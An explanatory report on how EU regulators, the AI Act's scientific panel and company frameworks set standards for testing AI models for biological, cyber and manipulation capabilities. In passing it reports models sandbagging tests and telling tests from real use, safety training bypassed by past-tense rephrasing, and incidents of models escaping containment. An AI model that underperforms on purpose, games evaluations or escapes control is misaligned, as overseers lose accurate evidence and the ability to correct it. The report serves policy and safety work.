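# How regulators and their scientific panels set standards for testing AI models for biological, cyber-attack and manipulation capabilities

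## What dangerous-capability tests are and who carries them out

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI model could materially help someone cause large-scale harm, for instance by making a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or manipulating large numbers of people. The companies that build the models, government institutes and independent research groups all run such tests. Since August 2025, the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has required the companies behind the most capable models to test them. The European Commission's AI Office supervises this duty, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts has advised the office since June 2026.

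The models tested are general-purpose ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, uses the term for models that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text or computer code, producing images or operating a computer. A narrow AI program does one thing, such as ranking search results or playing chess. A general-purpose model gets its breadth from training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers to fit the patterns in a very large and varied body of data. Its developers cannot always predict what it will be able to do after training.

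One model can raise biological, cyber and manipulation risks at once because its abilities are broad. A model that can write working code can also help write malicious code. Its ability to summarise scientific literature might help someone plan an attack, and its ability to explain things clearly can also change what people believe. Separating the useful abilities from the harmful ones is hard, but Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats.

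The AI Act turns this into legal categories. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* summarises the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that displays "significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. Some of these models are classed as having "systemic risk" because their high-impact capabilities could damage public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole on a large scale. Only the "providers" of models with systemic risk, meaning the companies that develop them and place them on the market, must carry out the evaluations discussed here. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" differently, to mean the effects of widespread AI use on jobs and human autonomy.

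### Five activities behind one word

People in the field call almost any of this work "evaluation" or "red-teaming", terms that cover at least five activities. Suppose a school gives its pupils a chat assistant that runs on a general-purpose model. The school wants the assistant to explain the material but not write pupils' essays, so it has instructed the assistant to refuse requests for essays and added a filter that blocks them.

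| Activity | What testers want to know | The question at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | What the model can do at its best | With the filter off and good instructions, can the model write an essay that earns a top mark? |
| Propensity testing | What the model tends to do | When a pupil asks only for help with a plan, how often does the assistant write the whole essay anyway? |
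| Red-teaming | Where the model or its protections break | What tricks can a determined group of testers find to get an essay out of it? |
| Safeguard testing | How well the protections work | Out of a hundred requests for an essay, some of them disguised, how many do the refusals and the filter stop? |
| Uplift study | What difference the model makes to people | Do pupils with the assistant hand in better essays than pupils with a library and a search engine? |

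The answers can differ so much that someone could cite one result to call an assistant safe and another, from the same week, to call it unsafe. The model might write superb essays but almost never offer one unasked. The filter might stop 95% of requests, while a red team finds that it lets through requests for one paragraph at a time. Pupils' marks might not change, because the school makes them write their essays by hand in a supervised room.

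When the concern is misuse, it makes sense to test capability first, because a person supplies the harmful intent and the model only has to be able to help. Testers therefore try to bring out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, a larger computing budget or further training, a process called elicitation. If they make little effort to do this, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. Propensity matters more as models act on their own, because they could then cause harm without being asked to.

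Red-teaming lets testers adapt to the system in front of them, which a fixed list of questions does not. Bengio and colleagues stress that a red team's failure to find a problem does not show that the risk is low, and that the outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and what tools the model can use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for measuring uplift, also criticizes red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, and their reports for rarely comparing that content with what a motivated person could manage using ordinary web search.

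Uplift studies make that comparison. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 review, defines them as studies of whether people can perform malicious tasks better with AI than without it, and notes that the same design works for harmless tasks such as customer support. Of the five, uplift studies come closest to answering the question a regulator cares about, but their results also depend the most on how the study is designed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on models that developers publish for download, observes that uplift trials are increasingly cited in decisions about releasing models. The results depend on which participants the researchers recruit, how long they give them and which tasks they set, and people often act on a study without clearly understanding when its assumptions stop holding.

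The same paper divides misuse testing by method, into automated assessments, expert red-teaming and uplift trials. These methods do not match the categories in the table one to one. An automated assessment, for example, is a set of tasks that a computer can run and score in bulk, and it can measure capability, propensity or the strength of a filter. So the statement "the company ran automated evaluations" does not specify which of these the company measured.

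### The evaluation gap

A model's performance in tests before release, even careful ones, does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap.

Many benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare models, don't measure the ability they are meant to measure. A model can often use a shortcut to pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question, in which case its score overstates what it knows. A good score also doesn't show that a model will behave reliably. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers tuned models to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on benchmarks as the more reliable versions. Nobody can list in advance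 every way a model might fail. For example, researchers have bypassed models' safety training just by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

Tests can overstate or understate a model's capabilities, which makes rules harder to write. Benchmark results often overstate practical usefulness because real tasks are messier than test tasks. But models can also underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments, and models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. A company may take unnecessary precautions if a score is too high, or release a dangerous model without the necessary ones if it is too low.

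In 2025, several developers' tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so the developers released the models with additional safeguards. That seems a sensible response to weak evidence, but it falls far short of measuring the risk. In older safety-critical industries, a product often has to meet a numerical threshold for reliability. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet offer such assurances about an AI system's harmful behaviours.

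### Who tests, and what each party lacks

The provider knows the most about its model, including what data went into it, what safety problems came up during development and how it did on internal tests. It may also have a stronger model in-house than any the public can use. But the provider wants to release its product. If it holds a model back for more testing, it risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, and much of the harm from misuse would fall on other people. It therefore lacks credibility as the judge of its own model. It may also lack classified information about weapons.

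External evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are organisations that test a provider's model but are independent of the provider. They have specialist skills and no product to sell. However, they need income and access to the model, and may have to get both from the company whose model they are testing.

The regulator, which in the EU is the AI Office, wants evidence good enough to decide whether a provider has complied with the law. It has legal authority that external evaluators lack, but companies hold most of the facts, and public institutions generally struggle to build up the technical staff to interpret them. Some public bodies test models without being regulators. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, develops evaluations and publishes Inspect, a software tool for running them, but does not enforce a statute as the AI Office does.

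The scientific panel has expertise and is, at least on paper, independent. The Commission appointed its members in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their employers. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* gives their terms as two years and lists evaluation methods among the panel's subjects. The members advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks, but they do not yet have a body of finished work. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel spent the afternoon of 23 November 2026 discussing the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among other areas. By then it had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents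 in which models escaped containment.

AI companies have the best access to their models but the worst incentives for testing them, while outside testers with better incentives have less access and often less skill. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues accept that companies might fairly pay most of the cost of testing advanced models, since they gain the most from them. But they distinguish paying for a test from designing it, running it or interpreting the result, because a company's interests can bias each of those steps. Developers can even prompt or train a model to hide an ability or reach a chosen score. Outside evaluators that depend on contracts from AI companies also have a reason to keep those companies happy.

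Thurnherr and colleagues set out four ways to organise the development of tests:

- A government institute can do everything itself. It gains independence, secure handling and access to classified material, at a high price and without helping an independent testing sector to grow.
- It can hire experts to work jointly with it, which adds specialist knowledge along with the cost of coordination.
- Institutes or companies can give grants to third parties, who are free to experiment and to repeat each other's work, but whose quality is harder to control.
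- The AI companies can build the tests. They have the expertise and can do it cheaply, and they have the conflict of interest.

The memo advises asking first who is capable of building a given test, then which of them is suitable. It recommends that a government institute work in-house on tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because these tests may need classified information and deep access to the model. For uplift studies that use only unclassified biology, it recommends that governments fund several third parties and perhaps also require companies to build tests, provided that an outsider can verify them. It recommends the same for cyber-misuse tests that don't require access to the model's inner workings.

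How much it matters who built a test seems to depend largely on the proviso about verification. A company's conflict of interest matters less if a public body can quickly tell whether the company's test works, but otherwise it applies in full. The paper says its framework is too coarse to settle every case.

The AI Office is working on the same problem by exploring two ideas for outside evaluators, neither of which is a rule yet. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, from October 2026, reports on a proposal to score evaluators on their qualifications and on their freedom from a provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office asks experts about embedded evaluations, in which outsiders would work inside a company with access like an employee's.

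### What "standard" can mean

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of GPAI models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing, which is roughly what engineers call red-teaming. This legal duty already applies, but the article does not supply the protocols, though someone who read only the Act might suppose that they already exist.

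The July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a Safety and Security chapter that covers evaluations. The European Commission has endorsed the code as a way to show compliance with the AI Act, but a provider may decline to sign it and show compliance in some other way.

The AI Office's October report on external evaluators is close to official guidance, which tells companies how the regulator currently interprets the law. The report covers who is fit to test rather than how to test for a given danger, and the AI Office says its views may change as the field develops.

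Engineers usually use the word "standard" more narrowly, to mean a technical specification that a recognised standards body has drafted and adopted. In EU law the important kind is the harmonised standard. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission requests a standard from the European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI), experts draft it, and the Commission checks the result against the law. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. Companies that follow the Code of Practice do not get this presumption.

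Article 40 of the Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but none exists for dangerous-capability tests. The standards now being drafted are for "high-risk AI systems", a separate category of the Act with its own requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. CEN and CENELEC adopted one AI Act standard, EN 18286:2026, in July 2026, but it covers how a company organises its quality management, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying the launch of standards for general-purpose models to test the Code of Practice first, so they may be some way off.

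That leaves common practice, meaning what developers and evaluators happen to do. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks that describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues report that these frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define the capability levels that matter, and what follows when a model reaches one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes the whole evaluation field as methodologically immature and its assessments as frequently opaque. For now, "the state of the art" in Article 55 has to refer largely to these practices, and the Code is the main official attempt to organize them.

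## How the EU's scientific panel works and what it can decide

The AI Act's scientific panel helps develop methods for testing models but cannot require anyone to use them. Under *Article 68*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the panel's job is to "advise and support" the AI Office, including by contributing to tools and methods, such as benchmarks, for evaluating what general-purpose models can do. The article does not oblige the AI Office to adopt the panel's advice, and a provider does not break the law merely by ignoring a panel opinion.

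An opinion could still influence how providers test their models, because Article 55 requires state-of-the-art tests but does not specify the protocols. A method published by experts the Commission chose would be an obvious reference point, and a provider that used a weaker method would probably have to explain why. But this would depend on the AI Office choosing to rely on the opinion when it judged the provider's tests.

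The panel has to divide its time between test methods and other work. Under the same article, its tasks include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks, advising on which models belong in the systemic-risk class, and helping to develop templates. National market surveillance authorities, which police AI products in each member state, can also ask for its help, although the AI Office decides whether each request is necessary and proportionate. The Commission can also appoint individual panel members to test a model on its behalf.

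### From a question to an opinion

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out most of the procedure. If the AI Office wants advice on, for example, how hard a provider must try to bring out a model's abilities before relying on a low score, the Commission consults the panel's chair and chooses members for the task. It considers their expertise, their availability, and any conflicts of interest or security concerns. It may appoint a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors. It must consult members before appointing them, and they can volunteer.

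The panel can hold a hearing to collect evidence from outsiders, such as companies that run elicitation tests. At least three members must request a hearing, and the chair may then ask the panel's secretariat to organise it. The secretariat must publish a list of participants and the hearing's conclusions.

The regulation leaves voting on ordinary opinions to the panel's rules of procedure, so those rules determine how a draft by three people becomes the opinion of a panel of 60. They may include a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless someone objects by a deadline. Specialists disagree about test methods, and this procedure could make a draft on them the panel's official view even if most members had never studied it. A biologist's proposal would face a different problem in a full vote, because it would need support from lawyers and computer scientists who may not be able to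 judge it.

The secretariat must publish opinions and recommendations without undue delay, except where this would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union". The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) refers to a broader exception for interests protected by the EU's law on access to documents, such as public security. The secretariat may well need that exception for advice on biological tests, because a full description of a test's questions could be hazardous.

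Members can also start work on their own initiative. The regulation provides pay only for rapporteurs and contributors on tasks the AI Office has requested, so work members start themselves appears to be unpaid apart from expenses.

The AI Office runs the panel's secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest and checks that members follow the rules of procedure. It also proposes those rules, and the panel can adopt them only with the secretariat's agreement. The Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair after the panel recommends candidates. Article 68 forbids members from taking instructions from anyone, but they depend on the body they advise for staff, paid assignments and most of their access to companies' information.

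### Votes of 20 and 31

Beyond giving advice, the panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, and it can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert. The table shows how many members must support each step when all 60 seats are full.

| What the panel wants to do | Support it needs | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a hearing | 3 members and the chair | The secretariat organises it |
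| Ask for a provider's documents or information | An appointed rapporteur and 20 members | The AI Office accepts or refuses, with reasons for a refusal |
| Send a qualified alert | 31 members | The AI Office launches measures or closes the alert |
| Adopt rules of procedure | 31 members and the secretariat | The rules take effect and the secretariat publishes them |

An information request needs 20 votes, one third of the members. The rapporteur must show that they cannot do the task without the information and that they are asking for no more than the task needs. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide from when it considers the request complete, and it can ask for further details before then. If it agrees, the Commission may send the provider a formal demand.

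Only the rapporteur and the contributors may read the reply, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use the material only for the stated purpose and explain how it will be protected. This is a reasonable way to handle trade secrets, but at least 17 of the 20 members who backed the request never see the reply. If the panel later votes on an alert based on that material, most members will have to rely on their colleagues' account of it.

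The requirement for an appointed rapporteur could also limit the panel's freedom to start its own work, because the panel does not appoint rapporteurs. One article of the regulation gives that power to the Commission, and another mentions the secretariat. Read literally, these articles prevent members who begin an inquiry on their own initiative from requesting a company's data until the Commission or the secretariat has appointed one of them as rapporteur. The rules of procedure may offer a way round this.

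Under the regulation, a qualified alert needs a simple majority of all the panel's members, which is 31 of 60. If 45 members voted and 30 of them supported an alert, it would fail despite having two-thirds of the votes cast. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting against, unless the rules of procedure treat silence as consent. The regulation's preamble gives an alert's possible implications for the provider as the reason for requiring this majority.

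To issue an alert under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel must have "reason to suspect" either that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. The panel could therefore alert the Commission to a model that took less computing power to train but did alarmingly well on a test of cyber-attack skills. If the Commission then designated the model, its provider would fall under Article 55.

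An alert must give reasons and contain at least:

- the provider's point of contact;
- a description of the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for the alert;
- any other information that the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered itself.

The list does not include a test result, so the panel could base an alert on an incident, an outside researcher's findings or a provider's own published report. This suits a warning system because the panel has no guaranteed access to models and may have to act before anyone has run a good test. The AI Office still has to decide whether the evidence justifies action, and the provider could easily challenge a badly designed test.

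Once it has a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to evaluate it and decide whether to launch measures, which can range from demanding information to testing the model or requesting changes from the provider. It must first inform the European AI Board, on which the member states sit. If it goes ahead, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures. If it decides against measures, it closes the alert. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses an information request, but not when it closes an alert. So 31 members can force the AI Office to decide within two weeks, but not to take measures or, apparently, to explain why it took none.

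### Who sits on the panel

Applicants to the panel had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas. These included capability evaluation (such as red-teaming and uplift studies), cyber offence, the measurement of computing power, and misuse, including chemical and biological risks and the manipulation of populations. Each member has one vote on an alert, whatever their field.

The panel must include between one and three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, provided that suitable people apply and the panel still has the expertise it needs. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of these 30 countries, so a panel of 60 needs at least 48 and can have up to 12 members from elsewhere. The European Commission lists 49 members from the 30 countries and 11 from elsewhere. Of the 30 countries, only Liechtenstein has no member.

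Kai Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, objected to these quotas before the Commission had chosen anyone. Zenner works for a member of the European Parliament but wrote in a personal capacity. He said member states had pressed the Commission into including quotas by using their power to approve the regulation. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have someone ready to advise on such a young field. He wanted the Commission to use the exception for missing expertise and to look for specialists who closely follow the leading models, including younger researchers who would do the work themselves. He thought earlier European expert groups had included too many generalists.

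The legal case for the quotas is that the AI Act requires "fair gender and geographical representation", although it sets no numbers. The quotas could also help in practice. The Act's preamble says national authorities should be able to call on the panel to strengthen their own capacity to enforce the Act, and a member from a country with few AI specialists might help that country's authority do so. Other countries might also be less willing to accept advice from a panel drawn from four or five large ones.

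However, nationality is a poor guide to either of these things. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in Germany, announced that Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin had joined the panel. The Commission lists them under Egypt, Ukraine and China, so they take up three of the 12 seats open to other nationalities. Mantas Mazeika counts as Lithuanian but works at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American research organisation, according to its *Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). The list of nationalities alone is not enough to judge whether Zenner was right about expertise. The quotas probably matter more for votes in which everyone counts equally than for drafting, which the Commission assigns to a few people according to their expertise.

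### Independence, and members who test models

During their term, members may not be employees of an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, but they may have worked for one before. The declaration form asks about the previous five years, including any employment, consultancy, research support and expert testimony. It also asks about current investments of more than €10,000 in any company with an interest in the panel's field, and about the interests of spouses, parents and children.

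Commission staff decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as by keeping them out of certain drafting work and votes. The Commission publishes members' declarations so that the public can scrutinise them. It also takes technical steps to keep the declarations out of search results, which protects members' privacy but makes scrutiny harder.

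These rules target ties to providers and deal less with members who work for organisations that test providers' models. Most of the panel are academics, according to the European Commission, and the rest come from independent research, civil society or bodies linked to the public sector. ELLIS, a network of AI researchers, says ten of the 60 members belong to it. But the panel also includes Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the evaluator Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI, a research organisation that red-teams models. An evaluator can have a contract with a provider without its staff having one themselves, so a literal reading of the ban would not exclude them.

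Zenner thought the panel needed such people. They have tested models for dangerous capabilities from outside the leading companies, and they know how long a serious test takes and which kinds of access companies tend to withhold. An academic who has only worked with released models may recommend a protocol that nobody can carry out in the few weeks before a launch.

These members could have a conflict of interest if they help write rules for their own industry. The AI Office is considering how to judge whether external evaluators are qualified and independent, and the panel may well advise on it. A member could favour a requirement that their own organisation already meets and its competitors do not, even if no provider gains from it. Incidents could also create conflicts. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner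 responsible for technology, listed loss-of-control incidents when she spoke to the panel in October, including some at independent organisations that evaluate models.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, wanted a stricter approach from the start. Its letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), argues that companies have invested so heavily in universities and think tanks that the Commission cannot manage conflicts of interest and should eliminate them. It also warns that providers will be able to get decisions overturned in court if the panel is not objectively impartial, citing a March 2024 ruling in a pharmaceutical case. If the Commission ran out of experts without conflicts, it could put those with conflicts on the Advisory Forum, a separate body for industry, civil society and academia.

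Zenner and ICCL disagree about how hard it is to find experts without conflicts of interest. Zenner thinks the best people often have some contact with industry, perhaps through a research grant or a red-teaming contract, and that this is acceptable if enough other members have none and the panel is impartial as a group. ICCL expected the Commission to have no trouble finding excellent academics without conflicts. That may be true of experts in law or statistics, but it seems less likely for people who have tested unreleased models, because the companies control access to those models.

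Restrictions on individual members should work reasonably well when the panel discusses one company, since an evaluator who has a contract with it can leave the room. They are harder to apply to general test methods, in which every evaluator has some stake. For that work, it would help to appoint a rapporteur from outside the evaluation business and hear evidence from evaluators in public. The regulation allows both steps but does not require them.

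### What the panel has done so far

The Commission opened applications for the panel in June 2025 (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and appointed the members on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply. The panel is separate from the United Nations' Independent Scientific Panel on AI, which was the subject of a General Assembly briefing on 19 June 2026 (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

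On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen about cases in which developers had lost control of models. The members also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, and whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing. The panel then supplied its questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports, from an interview with Virkkunen, that the AI Office sent the two companies a further round of questions on 6 November. The Commission can send such requests on its own authority, so the panel could help write them without holding the one-third vote.

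The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Both took part in the Advisory Forum's meeting on 16 November. The forum adopted its rules of procedure at that meeting, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

A week later the panel met in person for the first time. The European Commission reports that in the morning the AI Office described its first enforcement actions and the subjects it wants scientific advice on, and invited members to suggest other topics. In the afternoon the panel discussed the scope of its first work on evaluations and on the main risks, including loss of control. It is due to develop this work over the coming months.

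By late November 2026 the panel had published no opinion or recommendation on how to test a model, and there was no sign of published rules of procedure. No one had announced a qualified alert either, though this is weaker evidence that the panel has not sent one. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish opinions and recommendations but does not mention publishing alerts, so the AI Office could receive and close an alert without the public hearing of it.

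## Turning a legal risk into something that can be measured

Before anyone can test a model for "systemic risk", someone has to decide which harms count, who might cause them, where a model would help and how much help is too much. The main official text on these decisions is the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose drafting was led by the independent experts Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). The chapter sets out the steps a company should follow, but the company chooses the numbers.

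### The four risks and the rules for judging them

Every provider that signs the chapter must assess four "specified systemic risks". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, gives their definitions, in short:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** a model enables attacks or accidents involving these weapons or materials.
- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
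- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The definitions of CBRN and cyber offence risks include two effects a model could have: significantly lowering the barriers for malicious people, or significantly increasing the damage they can do. The Code doesn't define "significantly". The two effects need different tests, because the first is mostly about what novices can do with a model and the second about what experts can do.

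Providers must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. An appendix lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities that might contribute to a systemic risk, along with features of a model's setting, such as its access to tools and its number of users. The appendix doesn't match these to the four risks, so each provider has to work out which capabilities matter for which risk.

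For each risk, the company writes scenarios in which the harm might happen, and decides how many it needs and how detailed they should be. It then traces the path from the model to the harm. People in the field usually call this threat modelling, but the Code calls it "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity. After testing the model, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can express the estimate as a range of probabilities and a sum in euros, or as a word like "moderate".

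The company must also set "systemic risk tiers", the Code's version of thresholds. For the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers in terms of what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must describe in general terms which protections each tier would require, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

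The company has to explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, because reaching a tier does not automatically make the risk unacceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the test, the test understated the model's abilities, or someone gets around the safeguards. It can go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. A company with a very capable model could therefore release it by arguing that the safeguards are strong enough.

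A company can skip some duties, including external evaluation, if a new model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must foresee no materially different scenario and know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. Comparing two models is easier than deciding how much capability is too much, but any mistake in the first assessment carries over to the second model.

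The drafters dropped key performance indicators only late in the process. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published four months before the final Code, left them out, sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and said not to expect any in the final version.

### A cyber example, from the law to a score

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is about to release a model that is good at writing software. The table traces one risk from the legal text to a test score, using invented numbers.

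| Link | In the example | Who makes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal category | Cyber offence, including attacks on critical infrastructure | EU lawmakers defined systemic risk, and the Code's drafters named cyber offence |
| Threat model | Five criminals with ordinary IT skills want to shut down hospital networks for ransom | The company |
| Where the model would help | The group can get into one computer but has nobody skilled enough to take over the rest of the network | The company |
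| Capability needed | Completing a long series of steps in an unfamiliar network without human help | The company, starting from the Code's broad entry for "offensive cyber capabilities" |
| Test | 20 attempts to take over a simulated network | The company and any external evaluators, under the Code's rules on test quality |
| Score that triggers action | 6 successes out of 20 | The company |

The company makes, or helps make, every choice after the first. The AI Office receives the company's full framework and, since August 2026, has been able to enforce the Act if it disagrees, but its assessment starts from the company's own reasoning.

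The choice of threat model can determine the result before anyone runs a test. If the company considered only a foreign intelligence agency, it might conclude that the AI model adds little, because the agency already employs people who can take over a network. But the same AI model could give the five criminals the one skill they lack.

The scoring rule can matter just as much. Say the model succeeds in 3 attempts, fails in 12 and refuses to continue in 5. If the company counts the refusals as failures, the success rate is 15%, well below the 30% that triggers action. If it leaves them out, the rate is 20%. If it counts them as successes, because someone might find a way around them, the rate is 40% and the company has to act.

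Martino Lena (2026) writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI made this last choice when it tested GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model. She considers it a defensible judgment about whether it is worse to overestimate a model or to miss a dangerous ability, but objects that nothing in OpenAI's report distinguishes it from a purely technical decision.

The company also has to decide how many attempts the criminals would get. If each attempt has a 15% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give them about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. The average success rate would be a poor guide to the danger if failed attempts had no consequences for them, but a better one if the first failure alerted the hospital.

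### The thresholds companies have set

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the Code's rule on thresholds with the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. OpenAI uses the levels High and Critical, and Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels". Anthropic now uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The table shows some of these levels in shortened form.

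| Level | What the model can do | Whom it would help |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Not specified |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems | Not specified, as the model needs no human help |
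| Anthropic, CB-1 | It significantly helps with making known chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical training |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | It significantly helps with novel weapons that could do far more damage | More capable groups, such as teams with expert support |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift | It helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Not specified |

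None of these definitions contains a test score, so each company must judge which results show that a model has reached a level. Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" on its tests to warn it before a model reaches a level.

The companies also define their levels differently. OpenAI's cyber levels describe tasks, so a sufficiently realistic test could show that a model has reached one. Google DeepMind's level depends on expected harm, and so also on how many attackers would use the model and how well their targets are defended. Two companies could get identical test results and reach different conclusions while both followed their own rules.

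How much a model helps someone depends on what they could already use. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines its High level for biology by how much the model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. The same model would appear to add less if another company compared it with today's tools, which include other AI models.

The frameworks don't cover the same risks either. Anthropic's May 2025 policy set no formal threshold for cyber-attacks, and OpenAI's April 2025 framework set none for manipulation. Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold in September 2025. The Code requires tiers for both risks. A company may set additional tiers in the framework it sends to the AI Office, but the Code lets it publish only a summary of that document, so the public may be unable to check for them.

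In 2026 OpenAI applied both of its cyber levels, High and Critical, to its models. As a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February, according to that model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release). In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and in September *Path to Astra* named Astra as OpenAI's first model at that level. OpenAI then released Astra with restrictions on its cyber abilities.

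Critical is the highest tier on OpenAI's scale. The Code requires a scale to include a tier that the model has not reached, so if OpenAI uses this scale to comply, it now needs to add a tier above Critical.

In June, Anthropic judged in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model had not crossed CB-2, but wrote that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model can therefore seriously help dangerous people and still fall below the threshold. Readers also can't tell from these declarations whether Astra or Mythos 5 is more dangerous, because Astra's concerns cyber-attacks and Mythos 5's concerns biological and chemical weapons.

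### What public benchmarks cover

The AI Office would depend less on companies' own measurements if public benchmarks already covered the Code's risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well six benchmarks cover those risks. They chose five that leading developers commonly report and a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. Together the six contain 194,955 questions, more than half of them from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on 57 subjects.

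Experts labelled 597 of the questions with the Code's capabilities and propensities that each one tests. The researchers then compared labels from three language models with the experts' labels and used the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

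Only 31 questions tested offensive cyber abilities, 17 tested CBRN abilities and 5 tested the ability to act autonomously. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to "hallucinate", or present false information as fact.

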